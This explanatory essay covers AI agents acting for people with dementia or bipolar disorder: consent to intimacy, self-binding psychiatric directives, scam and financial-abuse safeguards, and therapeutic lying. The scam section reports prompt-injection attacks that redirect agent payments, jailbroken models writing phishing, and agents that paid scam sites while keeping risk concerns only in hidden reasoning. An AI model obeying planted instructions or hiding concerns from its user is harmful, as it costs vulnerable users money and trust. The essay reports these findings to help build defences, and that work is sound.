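An agent will face conflicts about companionship far more often than conflicts about dying. In 2007 the family of Sandra Day O'Connor, the retired US Supreme Court justice, disclosed that her husband, who had Alzheimer's, had begun a romance with another resident of his care home. Their son said that she was pleased to see him happy. Other spouses would be devastated, and some people would be appalled to learn that they might one day begin such a romance themselves.

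Sex with a partner who has lost capacity can also lead to prosecution. In 2015 Iowa prosecutors tried the husband of Donna Rayhons, the woman in Bromwich's example, for alleged sexual contact with her in her nursing home, and the jury acquitted him. *Sexual Advance Directives* (Boni-Saenz, 2016) argues that people should be able to consent to sex in advance, partly to protect their partners from prosecution.

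Under Boni-Saenz's proposal, the earlier consent to sex would need a signature and two witnesses. The person would also have to show by words or gestures that they want the contact now, and silence wouldn't count. He calls this a "consensus of consents". It avoids the dispute between earlier and later selves because it permits sex only when both agree. Dutch and Quebec law on advance requests for assisted dying similarly requires both a written request and present suffering.

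The proposal helps married couples most. It does little for someone who falls in love with a stranger at 80, because they gave no earlier consent to that person. Courts may not accept it. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that a person must actively consent throughout sexual activity and can't do so in advance for a time when they are unconscious. In England, the Mental Capacity Act bars anyone from consenting to sex on another person's behalf, so neither an attorney nor an AI agent could do it.

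### What an agent could observe

An agent with access to microphones, cameras or care notes would have far more evidence than the judges had, but it would have to interpret the same kinds of behaviour.

| What the patient did | How people interpreted it | What else it could mean | What an agent could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Bentley opened her mouth for a spoon | Consent to being fed | Reflex, or appetite without any decision | Whether she turns down some foods |
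| Mrs Harris accepted food | A change of mind | Reflex or lifelong habit | Whether she ever reaches for food herself |
| The Dutch patient hammered on doors | Unbearable suffering | Pain, or wanting to go home | When it happened and what calmed her |
| The Dutch patient sat up | Possible resistance, according to the review committee | A startled response to the injection | How she reacted to earlier injections |
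| Lee said that she wanted to live | A genuine wish (Choi) or a passing remark (Cantor) | Agreement with the way someone asked | Her answers to differently worded questions on several days |

These checks can separate a reflex from a preference. If Ruth opens her mouth for custard and shuts it for soup at fifty meals in a row, the agent has established that she likes custard, but not whether that preference should override her directive.

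Software can also hide the fact that someone inferred a wish from behaviour. A care home's system might record "accepted lunch" when a carer got the spoon in on the third attempt. A model that labels recordings as "distressed" or "content" was trained on labels from people who were also guessing. As with the record of Ruth's values, the agent should keep such interpretations separate from the original observations. Those observations should include how many times someone asked her and any sedative she had taken.

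Suppose Ruth is now 77 and lives in a care home. Most afternoons she holds hands with another resident, Arthur, and sometimes calls him by her husband's name. At 67 she told the agent that nobody could ever replace her husband. Her daughter is upset and asks the agent to tell staff to keep the two apart.

The agent shouldn't present that old remark as an instruction, because Ruth was describing her grief. It can tell Ruth's daughter that her mother looks for Arthur after lunch and is calmer on the days she sees him. Holding hands doesn't seem to harm her, and staff can step in if she starts to pull away.

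If Ruth and Arthur become more intimate, it matters a great deal whom she thinks she is with. If she believes he is her husband, she may be welcoming her husband and not Arthur. The agent should promptly tell the staff member responsible for residents' safety what name she calls him. Someone qualified then has to assess whether each of them can consent.

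## Can a person instruct the agent to overrule them during a psychiatric episode?

Someone who has had manic or psychotic episodes can reasonably tell an AI agent to delay large payments and phone a relative during the next one, even if he objects at the time. But a human has to check quickly that he is really ill, and the restrictions have to expire automatically. The agent can't have him treated against his will. In a few places, people can arrange such treatment with doctors in advance, and the rules for those arrangements are a good guide to designing the agent's rules.

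### Ulysses contracts

People often call a self-binding directive a Ulysses contract. As *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* retells Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He told them to block their ears with beeswax and ignore his pleas to be released.

An ordinary psychiatric advance directive records what someone would want in a crisis, such as which drugs suit them and which hospital they prefer. In a self-binding directive, according to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and can't cancel the agreement during the kind of episode they wrote it for.

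Dementia is different because lost capacity doesn't come back. A man who was manic in March can say in June whether he is glad that his sister took his bank card. He also knows what an episode is like, so Dresser's objection that people planning for dementia know too little about the disease has much less force in his case.

Later approval doesn't prove that overruling someone was right, though. It comes from the person when they are well, after others followed the wishes they had when well. Some people still stand by what they wanted while they were ill.

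### Where the law allows it

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, and the current rules date from 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, explain that anyone aged 16 or over can write one with their clinician once an independent doctor has confirmed that they have capacity. The directive must describe when treatment should start, what it should be, how long it may last and when it must stop.

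A court still has to authorise the treatment, which can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days. In interviews for a study with the same main title, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) heard about a patient who everyone, including the court, agreed needed treatment at once. The authorisation should have come within three days, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that a judge should hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. Few Dutch people have completed a directive. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, report that the 2020 law has not yet achieved one of its main aims, reducing coercion.

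In the United States, the rules vary by state. SMI Adviser, a resource on serious mental illness, counts 27 states that recognise psychiatric advance directives, though that figure may be out of date. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Avila, 2024) reports that up to 77 per cent of people with serious mental illness have said they want a directive, but as few as 4 per cent have one.

Srebnik and Kim found that in many states a person needs capacity to revoke a directive, so someone who loses capacity during an episode can't cancel it there. In Virginia, a surrogate can consent to treatment over the patient's protest if the directive explicitly allows it (Code of Virginia's *Health care decisions in the event of patient protest*). The Code also has a model form on which a doctor or clinical psychologist attests that the signer understands this provision.

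Washington State makes everyone choose. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), a directive must state whether the signer wants to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. If someone gave up that right, agreed in advance to hospital admission and now refuses to go in, the hospital can admit him only under these conditions:

- Two professionals find that he lacks capacity, and one of them records that nothing less restrictive would work.
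- His surrogate, if he named one, consents.
- Someone checks his capacity again within 120 hours.
- He stays no more than 14 days in any 21.

In Washington, once someone asks for a capacity assessment, professionals have 48 hours to complete it, or the law treats the patient as having capacity. He can also go straight to court. The state lets people bind themselves to treatment in advance, but they can still change their minds. If a patient asks to leave and acts on that request, the hospital must discharge him, and nobody may restrain him to keep him there, unless the ordinary law on detaining mentally ill people applies. The law review note *The Choice to Limit Choice* recommended that other states adopt similar provisions.

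In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 introduces advance choice documents, in which people record while they have capacity what they would want if they became seriously ill. Health bodies will have to tell people about the documents and help them write one, and must consider the particular benefit of doing this in the year after someone leaves hospital. Clinicians will have to take account of the documents, but the documents aren't self-binding, and nobody can detain a person on the basis of one.

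This part of the Act isn't in force. In July 2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* listed a few sections that had taken effect in February, mostly about prisoners and conditional discharge, and gave no timetable for the others. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, expects the first major reforms in 2028 and full implementation to take about a decade.

Scholten and colleagues say that, in the meantime, people can write a request in advance for a Mental Health Act assessment if particular symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary, but they can use the request as evidence.

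### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest survey came from the charity Bipolar UK, which emailed about 20,000 people on its mailing list in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 10 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent were undecided.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons given by 565 people with the condition. Among the 463 supporters, 89 per cent wrote that illness distorts their thinking, and only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits. Of the 65 opponents, half had practical worries, such as the plan going out of date, and 40 per cent thought their thinking during an episode was still valid. One opponent reported enjoying being manic, getting a lot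 done, and being far more destructive when depressed.

Involuntary treatment doesn't seem to have put people off the idea. More than a third of the supporters had been detained at least once, compared with a quarter of the opponents.

The 77 per cent figure is probably too high. Only about 6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea". Respondents had to say whether others should respect a person's care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it. The question didn't mention force or a locked ward, although some supporters clearly had those in mind. One wrote, "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed."

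### Trials of milder documents

Trials have tested plans that record people's preferences but aren't binding. In a joint crisis plan, the patient agrees with the clinical team and an independent facilitator on what should happen in a crisis (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, *CRIMSON* protocol, 2010). In the first trial, published by Claire Henderson and colleagues in 2004, 13 per cent of the 80 patients with a plan were admitted compulsorily, compared with 27 per cent of the 80 without. CRIMSON, a larger follow-up with 569 patients, found almost no difference, 18 per cent with a plan and 20 per cent without. Staff at some sites had made the planning part of routine meetings, where they gave little attention to what patients wanted.

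The French trial by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, had a better result. It included 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had had a compulsory admission in the previous year. Half could get a peer worker's help to write a directive. Peer workers are people with experience of mental illness whom the service employs to support others. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of that half had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 percentage points.

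A similar number of people were admitted in both groups. All 79 people admitted in the comparison group were hospitalized against their will at least once, while 17 of the 70 admitted in the directive group had only voluntary admissions.

The documents themselves may not explain most of the difference in compulsory admissions. About 25 more people in the directive group would have had a compulsory admission at the comparison group's rate, but clinicians followed a directive in a crisis for only 22 people. Unless nearly all of those directives prevented a compulsory admission, something else helped too, perhaps the time with a peer worker. The patients and their psychiatrists also knew who was in which group, which could have affected admission decisions.

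Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis that pooled five earlier trials and found a 25 per cent lower risk of compulsory admission. None of this shows what happens when people can't change their minds. An agent can easily help someone write a plan, and the French result suggests this help is worthwhile, but a chatbot is a poor substitute for a helper who has also been a psychiatric inpatient.

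### Acting early

The usual argument for self-binding is that ordinary law allows intervention too late. It generally requires a serious risk of harm, and a person can lose a job, a marriage and their savings without being dangerous. One Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that without the directive nobody could admit them, because "I just don't reach that level". A psychologist said delaying medication could double the length of one patient's stay. Some patients also found compulsory care less humiliating when it followed their own plan.

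But someone in the first days of an episode may still have capacity, and a person with capacity can refuse treatment. Gergel and colleagues think the survey eases this worry, because most respondents described a clear shift from healthy to distorted thinking. The Dutch patients with real directives were less sure. One directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and its writer found it hard to say where normal excitement ended. Another patient's sister told staff that things were going wrong. They replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within weeks it was clear that she was right.

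A sensible compromise is to let early signs start an assessment and to allow force only if the person turns out to lack capacity, though this gives up some of the benefit of acting early. Milder measures need less justification. British gamblers can bar themselves from all licensed betting sites for six months to five years without having their capacity tested first, and they can't cancel early. Delaying a large payment for two days is closer to that gambling ban than to a forced injection.

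Pressure to sign is harder to solve. One survey respondent had a "very controlling" family and was afraid of a permanent commitment. In Washington, relatives, the clinicians treating the person, and anyone who would profit from the treatment can't witness a directive, and insurers and hospitals can't require one. The ban on requiring directives should also cover banks, which might otherwise offer cheaper loans to customers with bipolar disorder who let an agent freeze their accounts.

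People also change their minds for good reasons. A woman may stop a drug while well because she wants to get pregnant, and forget that her directive still asks for it. Self-binding is harder to defend when doctors don't know whether treatment will help. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) discuss patients who ask for compulsory care because they don't trust their own suicidal impulses. They conclude that such care isn't justified when there is significant uncertainty about whether it would help or whether the patient lacks capacity. A directive is most defensible for someone whose episodes follow a known pattern and respond to a known treatment.

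### Daniel's instruction

Daniel, an invented example, is 38 and has had three manic episodes. In the last one he bought four used motorbikes in nine days and lost his job. While he is well, he tells the AI agent that runs his bank account to block large purchases and call his sister if he sleeps under three hours a night for three nights while spending heavily.

Washington lets a directive cover the signer's personal affairs as well as treatment, but no law was written for an instruction like this. An ordinary agent would probably lift the block as soon as Daniel told it to. Even if he had told it beforehand to ignore him, he could keep arguing, and models often give in to persistent users. The payment system should therefore enforce the block, like Google's spending cap, so that nothing he says to the model can lift it.

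His instruction also leaves out most of what the Dutch and Washington rules require:

| Part | What Daniel said | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three nights under three hours "while spending heavily" | The same sleep, recorded while he is wearing his watch, plus £1,500 in those three days on top of regular bills |
| First step | Block large purchases and call his sister | Tell Daniel why, hold payments over £300, and call his sister, then a friend if she doesn't answer |
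| Human confirmation | Nothing | Either of them can end the hold. Only a doctor's finding that he can't manage his spending can extend it past 48 hours |
| Limits | Nothing | Rent, food, medicine, travel home and legal advice always go through. His sister hears that the rule has fired, but not what he bought |
| Expiry | Nothing | The agent asks for a new assessment after five days and lifts the block after 14. The whole instruction lapses after a year unless he renews it |
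| Appeal | Nothing | The agent puts him in touch with a solicitor or advocate he chose while well, and sends them the log |
| Cancelling | Nothing | He can cancel whenever he likes, with effect a week later |
| Review | Nothing | He goes through the log with a nurse about a month after he recovers |

The sister can report that he is up all night, but she can't determine whether he has capacity. If a doctor finds that he lacks it, she needs legal authority to keep the block in place, so Daniel should also give her a lasting power of attorney for his finances.

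The 48-hour limit will sometimes fail to protect Daniel. A busy crisis team may not visit a man whose only symptom is overspending, and he could then buy the motorbikes when the hold ends. The limit is still the right default, because without it a company could keep a man's money from him for as long as the doctors were busy. The agent also shouldn't start a new hold on the same evidence. Daniel can improve his chances of being seen in time by asking his psychiatric team beforehand whom the agent should call.

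The one-week delay on cancelling is meant for the night when he feels wonderful and wants to delete everything. If he has really changed his mind, he will still want to cancel a week later.

Before he signs, the agent should run the rule on his old records and show him when it would have fired. He might learn that it would have caught two of his three episodes, one of them only after he had bought the second motorbike. If he has an episode every two years and the rule fires wrongly twice a year, his sister will get four false calls for every episode, and she may stop answering.

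### When the trigger is false

Suppose Daniel's mother is dying. He spends three nights in a chair beside her bed and pays for relatives' hotel rooms and flights. On the fourth morning he tries to pay a funeral director £2,400. The agent holds the payment and phones his sister, who has switched off her phone because she is grieving too.

Daniel is furious. Irritability is a symptom of mania, so an agent looking for symptoms could take his anger as confirmation and become surer the more he protested. That would be circular reasoning, like the first judge's in CT's case. The agent should relay his objections and never count them as evidence that he is ill.

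Under Daniel's original instruction, the agent would have had nobody else to call and no date on which to lift the block. In the safer version, it calls his friend, who knows about the death and lifts the block within minutes. The agent could also release the payment if it found the hospital's messages in his inbox. It shouldn't do so on Daniel's word alone, because he would also have a convincing story if he were manic.

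Even then, he has had to get a friend to vouch for him before he could pay for his mother's funeral. He might reasonably cancel the arrangement, or just stop wearing the watch. It could have gone much worse if the sister had answered half asleep, heard "Daniel may be manic" and rung his employer. The message should state only that the rule he set about sleep and spending has been triggered.

The rule can also miss an episode. Daniel might open an account the agent doesn't know about, or resign from his new job and spend nothing. A psychiatrist in the Dutch study warned that the next psychosis may look a bit different from the one a patient planned for. A patient in the same study added details to their directive after each illness, and Daniel can do the same.

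Suppose he becomes manic the following spring, and the agent holds payments for two motorbikes. A month after he recovers, a nurse goes through the log with him, without his sister in the room. He may be relieved and lower the limit to £200. Or he may say he had been saving for one of the bikes since January, and his messages may confirm it. In that case, he can tell the agent to allow any purchase he has planned for at least a month. If he would rather risk another episode without the instruction, the agent should delete it, even if his sister is sure it saved him.

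## Does an AI agent protect against financial abuse or make it easier?

An AI agent can protect against financial abuse or make it easier. It can check a new payee and hold a suspicious payment at any hour, which few families could do. It can also pay a scammer faster than the user would have, and it follows instructions from whoever is holding her phone. The outcome depends mostly on limits that the user sets while she still has capacity and that her bank enforces, because models are too easy to manipulate.

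### Who takes the money

Handling money takes memory, arithmetic and a sense of whom to trust, so it goes wrong early in dementia. Besides the late payments described earlier, Gresenz and colleagues found that credit scores start to fall about six and a half years before diagnosis and still haven't recovered years after it. *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020) also found more subprime credit, which is expensive credit for people with poor records, up to six years before diagnosis. Nobody has an obvious reason to look at the person's account during those years.

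A stranger has to find Ruth and win her trust, but a relative, carer or attorney may already have her bank card and know what she forgets. When Ron Acierno and colleagues phoned 5,777 Americans aged 60 or over for a study published in 2010, 5.2 per cent said a family member had financially abused them in the past year. The rate among people with dementia could be higher, since they are less able to notice the theft or answer such a survey.

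### What older people lose

Americans aged 60 or over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59 per cent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The average loss was about $38,500. Nearly half of the money went to fake investments and about $1 billion to fake technical support. Losses to people posing as government officials doubled to $413 million.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, counts fraud complaints separately from the FBI. People over 60 reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, five times as much as in 2020, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Only 46 per cent of the fraud reports gave an age, so this total is too low. The FBI and FTC figures may include some of the same cases, so adding them together could count some losses twice.

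Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud to older Americans in 2025 was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is so wide because under-reporting "is not well understood", particularly for large losses, according to the agency as quoted in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended in 2025 that agencies develop a government-wide estimate, but the FBI disagreed.

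Neither agency's figures measure financial abuse by relatives well. A son who misuses his mother's card in a shop isn't committing internet crime, and she is unlikely to report him to the FTC.

Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the 6 per cent of older victims who lost $100,000 or more account for 70 per cent of the money lost. A safeguard that catches only large transfers could therefore prevent much of the loss without anyone checking everyday purchases.

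### What banks and brokers already do

Bressler's *Updated FINRA Guidance Concerning the Protection of Senior Investors* describes two relevant rules from FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get contact details for someone the customer trusts. Rule 2165 lets them temporarily hold a payment from the account of a customer aged 65 or over if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer. AltsWire's *FINRA proposes changes to combat fraud and protect senior investors* notes that a trusted contact can't make transactions, so a dishonest nephew who became one would gain information but couldn't move the customer's money.

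A hold can currently last up to 55 business days. In 2026 FINRA proposed extending that to 145, nearly seven months, to give authorities more time to investigate. It also proposed a shorter "speed bump" for suspected fraud against customers of any age. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, Chris Iacovella, who runs a securities trade group, objects to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong. Such a freeze is a serious problem for someone who needs the money to pay for care.

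Britain has better evidence that rules like these can work. Since October 2024, banks have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a bank transfer. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves, as dementia often would. In the first 18 months, banks repaid £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in the cases the rule covers, according to the regulator (PSR, 2026).

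Losses from these scams also fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. The regulator commissioned that evaluation of its own policy, and banks had already been tightening their controls, so the rule may not explain the whole fall. The regulator found no sign that customers were significantly less cautious, although critics had worried that expecting refunds would make them careless.

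British banks can also delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The evaluation didn't cover these delays, so the 21 per cent figure doesn't show whether they work.

Neither British rule was written with AI agents in mind. If a fake shop fools Ruth's agent and she never sees the page, her bank might argue that nobody deceived her.

### The agent as guard

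An agent could give Ruth similar protection on every payment, with settings she chose. Sibstar, a British debit card for people with dementia, already lets a user or relative set spending limits through an app.

| Safeguard | A sensible setting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A monthly total for each payee as well as a cap on single payments | A scammer asks her to raise it, so an increase should take a week |
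| Delay | Two days for the first payment over £1,000 to anyone new | The scammer rings every few hours to keep her convinced |
| Payee check | Compare the name she gave with the name on the account, and ring a number she already had | The account belongs to a real person whom the scammer has also tricked |
| Second person | A message giving the amount and whether the payee is new | The second person is the thief |

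A £1,000 cap on each payment would still allow sixteen payments of £500 unless there is also a monthly limit. As with Daniel's purchases, the limits should be in the bank's system, where nobody can get around them by arguing.

The second person should preferably be someone who has no access to Ruth's money and won't inherit it. Her daughter may be honest and still think every gift to a friend is a warning sign, since the money would otherwise come to her.

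Acting quickly also helps after a mistake. The FBI asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, and in the 642 cases involving older victims in 2025, they froze about half of the $65 million at stake. An agent that spots a fraudulent payment the same evening can help Ruth report it before the thieves move the money.

### How well models spot scams

Models are good at recognising scams when asked to check for them. Topcuoglu (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones. General-purpose models were also better at detecting unfamiliar scams than models trained specifically for the task, which matters because scammers keep changing their stories.

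In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and 53 honest ones, then tested agents running on six AI models, though not the strongest of late 2026. When asked whether a site was a scam, the agents recognised 97 per cent of the scams. They wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the honest sites on average, with a range of 0 to 9 per cent across models.

As with the decline detectors, most flags would still be wrong, because scams are rare. If one in 200 of the new people and shops Ruth pays is a scammer, only about one flag in nine would be right. That is enough to justify asking a question and briefly delaying the payment, but not refusing it.

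Detectors that listen to conversations also make mistakes. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the best of four ready-made models missed fewer than 5 per cent of the scam conversations in one test set. By calculation from the published scores, about 15 per cent of its flags were wrong, and the share would be larger among ordinary phone calls.

### Fake sellers and planted instructions

The agents in the ScamWorld test did much worse when they were given a task. Given an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, they carried it out on 11 to 35 per cent of the scam sites, depending on the model. They went ahead in 28 per cent of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

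In 45 per cent of the runs in which an agent fell for the scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. In most of those runs the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so a person reading its messages would have had no warning. Agents most often justified going ahead by saying that the user had asked for the purchase. Some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee or a payment to a private individual.

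Developers therefore need to tell the agent that a limit of £500 is not permission to spend £500. When the researchers added a sentence to the request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying, three of the models fell for scams 24 percentage points less often and completed honest purchases 3 points less often. Telling them that the payments were real made almost no difference.

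By design, every scam site in the study showed a warning sign before the payment, which real scam sites may not do. The study also didn't test people on the same sites, so it doesn't show whether Ruth would be safer shopping by herself.

A scammer can also aim instructions at the agent instead of the user. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a payment service whose description tells agents to send the money to a different account, supposedly for regulatory reasons. The trick worked on several widely used models, though others refused, and the transaction records looked normal. It was one of 33 weaknesses documented on three working platforms. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests shopping agents with similar text planted in online shops.

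Even a user with a perfect memory would see nothing odd in any of this. The best protection is for the bank to check the payee without relying on anything the agent has read.

### Whoever holds the phone

As with Ruth's daughter and the shared password, the agent can't tell who is using it. A carer who knows Ruth's passcode can ask it in one sentence to pay "the usual £60" to a new account, then delete the conversation. To steal from her, the carer no longer needs to go to a cash machine or know how to use online banking.

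An agent can make this kind of theft easier to discover if the thief can't get at its log. The bank should ask for a fingerprint or face scan for each new payee. That won't stop a son who holds the phone up to his mother's face, so the log should go to someone other than him. If the thief holds her power of attorney, the reviewer described earlier should see every payment to the attorney's own account.

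Ruth can also misdirect the agent herself. A scammer on the phone may tell her what to type and how to answer each question, and current models tend to give in to a user who keeps insisting. Asking her whether she thinks it's a scam won't help much. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them hadn't known they were being scammed.

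The agent's provider may also make money from Ruth's spending. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in 2025, it said sellers would pay it a small fee on each sale and that the fee wouldn't affect which products users saw. But a company paid per sale has little reason to design an agent that asks Ruth whether she needs a third air fryer. For a user with dementia, the provider should switch off product suggestions and point out repeat purchases.

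### Scams made with AI

Older Americans reported losing $352 million in 2025 to scams that they connected with AI. That was the first year the FBI counted these scams separately, and the real figure is probably much higher, since victims often can't tell when AI was used. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested whether six leading models would write scam messages aimed at older people, such as fake benefit notices. With the right prompting, several models almost always wrote them, and 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers fell for AI-written emails. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

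Scammers can also clone a relative's voice from a short recording. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80 per cent of the time. Reported losses are small so far. The FBI counted just over $5 million in losses across all ages from AI "distress" calls, in which a loved one seems to be in trouble, compared with $632 million from investment scams involving AI.

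In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), many of the 37 participants, aged 70 to 94, already checked suspicious calls with their family, and some had agreed on a secret code word. Code words work poorly for people with dementia, who may forget them or give them to a friendly caller. An AI agent can instead check a suspicious call by ringing the number it has stored for the family member. It should never accept a familiar voice as authority for a payment.

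Some losses will happen where no agent can detect them. Older Americans reported losing $257 million in 2025 through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency. If Ruth used one, her agent would at most detect that she had withdrawn an unusual amount of cash.

### Ruth's new friend

Suppose Ruth is 71 and has mild dementia. Soon after her diagnosis, she asked her bank to hold any payment over £1,000 to someone she hadn't paid before for two days, and to tell her friend Margaret about it. She now asks her AI agent to send £8,000 to a new friend, Graham, who needs a van for work.

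The agent should tell Ruth at once that the payment is on hold under her own rule, and when the hold ends. Then it has to help work out whether she is free to make this choice, even if it is a bad one. Her capacity is only part of that question, because she may understand exactly how much £8,000 is and still be acting on a lie, as many victims without dementia do.

| Question | Suggests a free choice | Suggests exploitation |
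|---|---|---|
| Has she met him? | He comes to her gardening club, and Margaret knows him | They have only exchanged messages, and his camera is always broken |
| Who raised the subject of money? | She offered after hearing about the van | He asked, and it has to be today |
| Who knows about it? | She has told several friends | He asked her to keep it between them |
| Whose account is it? | His, in the name she knows | A company's, or a "cousin's" |
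| What if he never repays it? | "Then I've bought Graham a van" | "He'll pay me back on Friday", whatever anyone asks |

No single answer is enough, since many honest people are private about money. The person's savings also matter. In *Re Beaney*, a 1978 case about a mother with dementia who had signed over her house, the English High Court held that the larger a gift is compared with what someone owns, the more they must understand to make it. A gift of £8,000 therefore requires much less understanding from someone with savings of £150,000 than from someone with £9,000.

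Suppose the answers are all in the middle column. Margaret thinks the van is a terrible idea and that Ruth will never get the money back. Ruth says she has nobody else to spend it on this year. The agent can offer to draft a loan agreement, but it should send the payment when the two days are up. If it asked again every time Ruth opened the app, she would be right to switch to another agent.

If the answers are in the right-hand column, the agent should show her the evidence, with the name on the account next to the name Graham gave her. It should do this when he isn't on the phone, and again the next morning. If she agrees, Margaret can come round and look at the messages with her.

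Delaying a genuine payment does much less harm than letting a scam through. Suppose Ruth would pay £100 to avoid a two-day hold and the awkward conversation with Graham, and that the hold stops half of all scams. If the £8,000 request is a scam, the hold saves her £4,000 on average, so it is worth having if the chance of a scam is above 2.5 per cent. Few requests for £8,000 from someone she has never met would have a lower chance of being a scam than that.

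If the agent lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank may repay Ruth, provided the money went to another British account. It usually won't if Graham persuaded her to buy cryptocurrency first. He will probably ask for more, and someone else may then offer to recover the money for a fee. If the agent wrongly refuses a payment, Ruth may lose a friend and learn that she no longer controls her own savings. The calculation leaves out these harms, and they are the reason a hold needs an end date.

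The hardest case is when Ruth has seen the evidence, seems to understand it, and still says that Graham is genuine. Her disbelief alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity. The agent should decline to send the money itself, as a bank clerk might, tell her so plainly, and give her the bank's number. She can still make the payment without the agent, and the bank can use its own power to delay it. The objection that the agent is overruling a competent adult does have some force if it handles everything for her. The agent would be wrong to pretend that the payment had failed, or to freeze her account.

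If a professional finds that Ruth can't make this decision, an attorney for her finances takes over. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the attorney may make only modest gifts, on occasions such as birthdays or to charities Ruth might have supported. An £8,000 gift to Graham or to her daughter would need the Court of Protection's permission.

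## May an AI carer deceive a person with dementia?

An AI agent can usually comfort someone with dementia without telling them anything untrue, and it has more time to try than a busy carer. It should tell an outright lie only if the person gave permission while they had capacity, and someone independent should check how it uses that permission.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose Ruth is 76, has moderate dementia and still lives at home. At half past five she asks the agent when her husband, who died more than ten years ago, will be back from work.

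The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, held an inquiry into such situations between 2014 and 2016. Its panel of 21 included two people with dementia and two family carers. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) describes the five kinds of response the panel identified, from most to least truthful. The table applies them to Ruth.

| Response | What a carer might say | What could go wrong |
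|---|---|---|
| Tell the whole truth | "He died, Ruth. Shall we look at his photographs?" | She grieves as if for the first time, then forgets |
| Look for the meaning | "How did the two of you meet?" | She still wants to know when he will be home |
| Distract | "Come and see the tulips" | The worry returns in ten minutes |
| Go along with it | "It's only half past five. He's a hard worker!" | She waits up for him |
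| Lie | "He rang. He'll be home at seven" | At seven he isn't there |

The panel advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and move down the list only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. It would reserve lies, meaning falsehoods the carer starts, for preventing physical or psychological harm. It also thought some distress is part of adult life. At one care home, a woman kept asking for her dead husband. Staff took her to her room and went through photographs and stories of his life, including his funeral. She grieved, but she was also relieved that things were starting to make sense.

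The milder responses are closer to lying than the panel suggests. In its example of distraction, the carer first says "I'm not sure", though she knows that the husband is dead. In its example of going along, the carer agrees that it makes sense for him to be at work. Most people would forgive a tired carer for either, but a developer who copied those lines into an agent would be programming it to lie.

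"How did the two of you meet?" doesn't have this problem. It is a real question, it doesn't imply that he is alive or dead, and Ruth may have wanted company more than a time.

### How often carers lie

Most carers lie to the people they look after at least occasionally. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites studies in which more than 90 per cent did so, and a researcher on the inquiry panel put the figure for professional carers at 98 per cent. These figures count carers who lie, so they don't show how often residents are lied to. The studies may also count different things as lies, since *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* notes that the dementia literature has no clear definition of a lie.

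According to the Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland*, professional codes treat lying to patients as always unacceptable, but health professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia all accept it in some circumstances.

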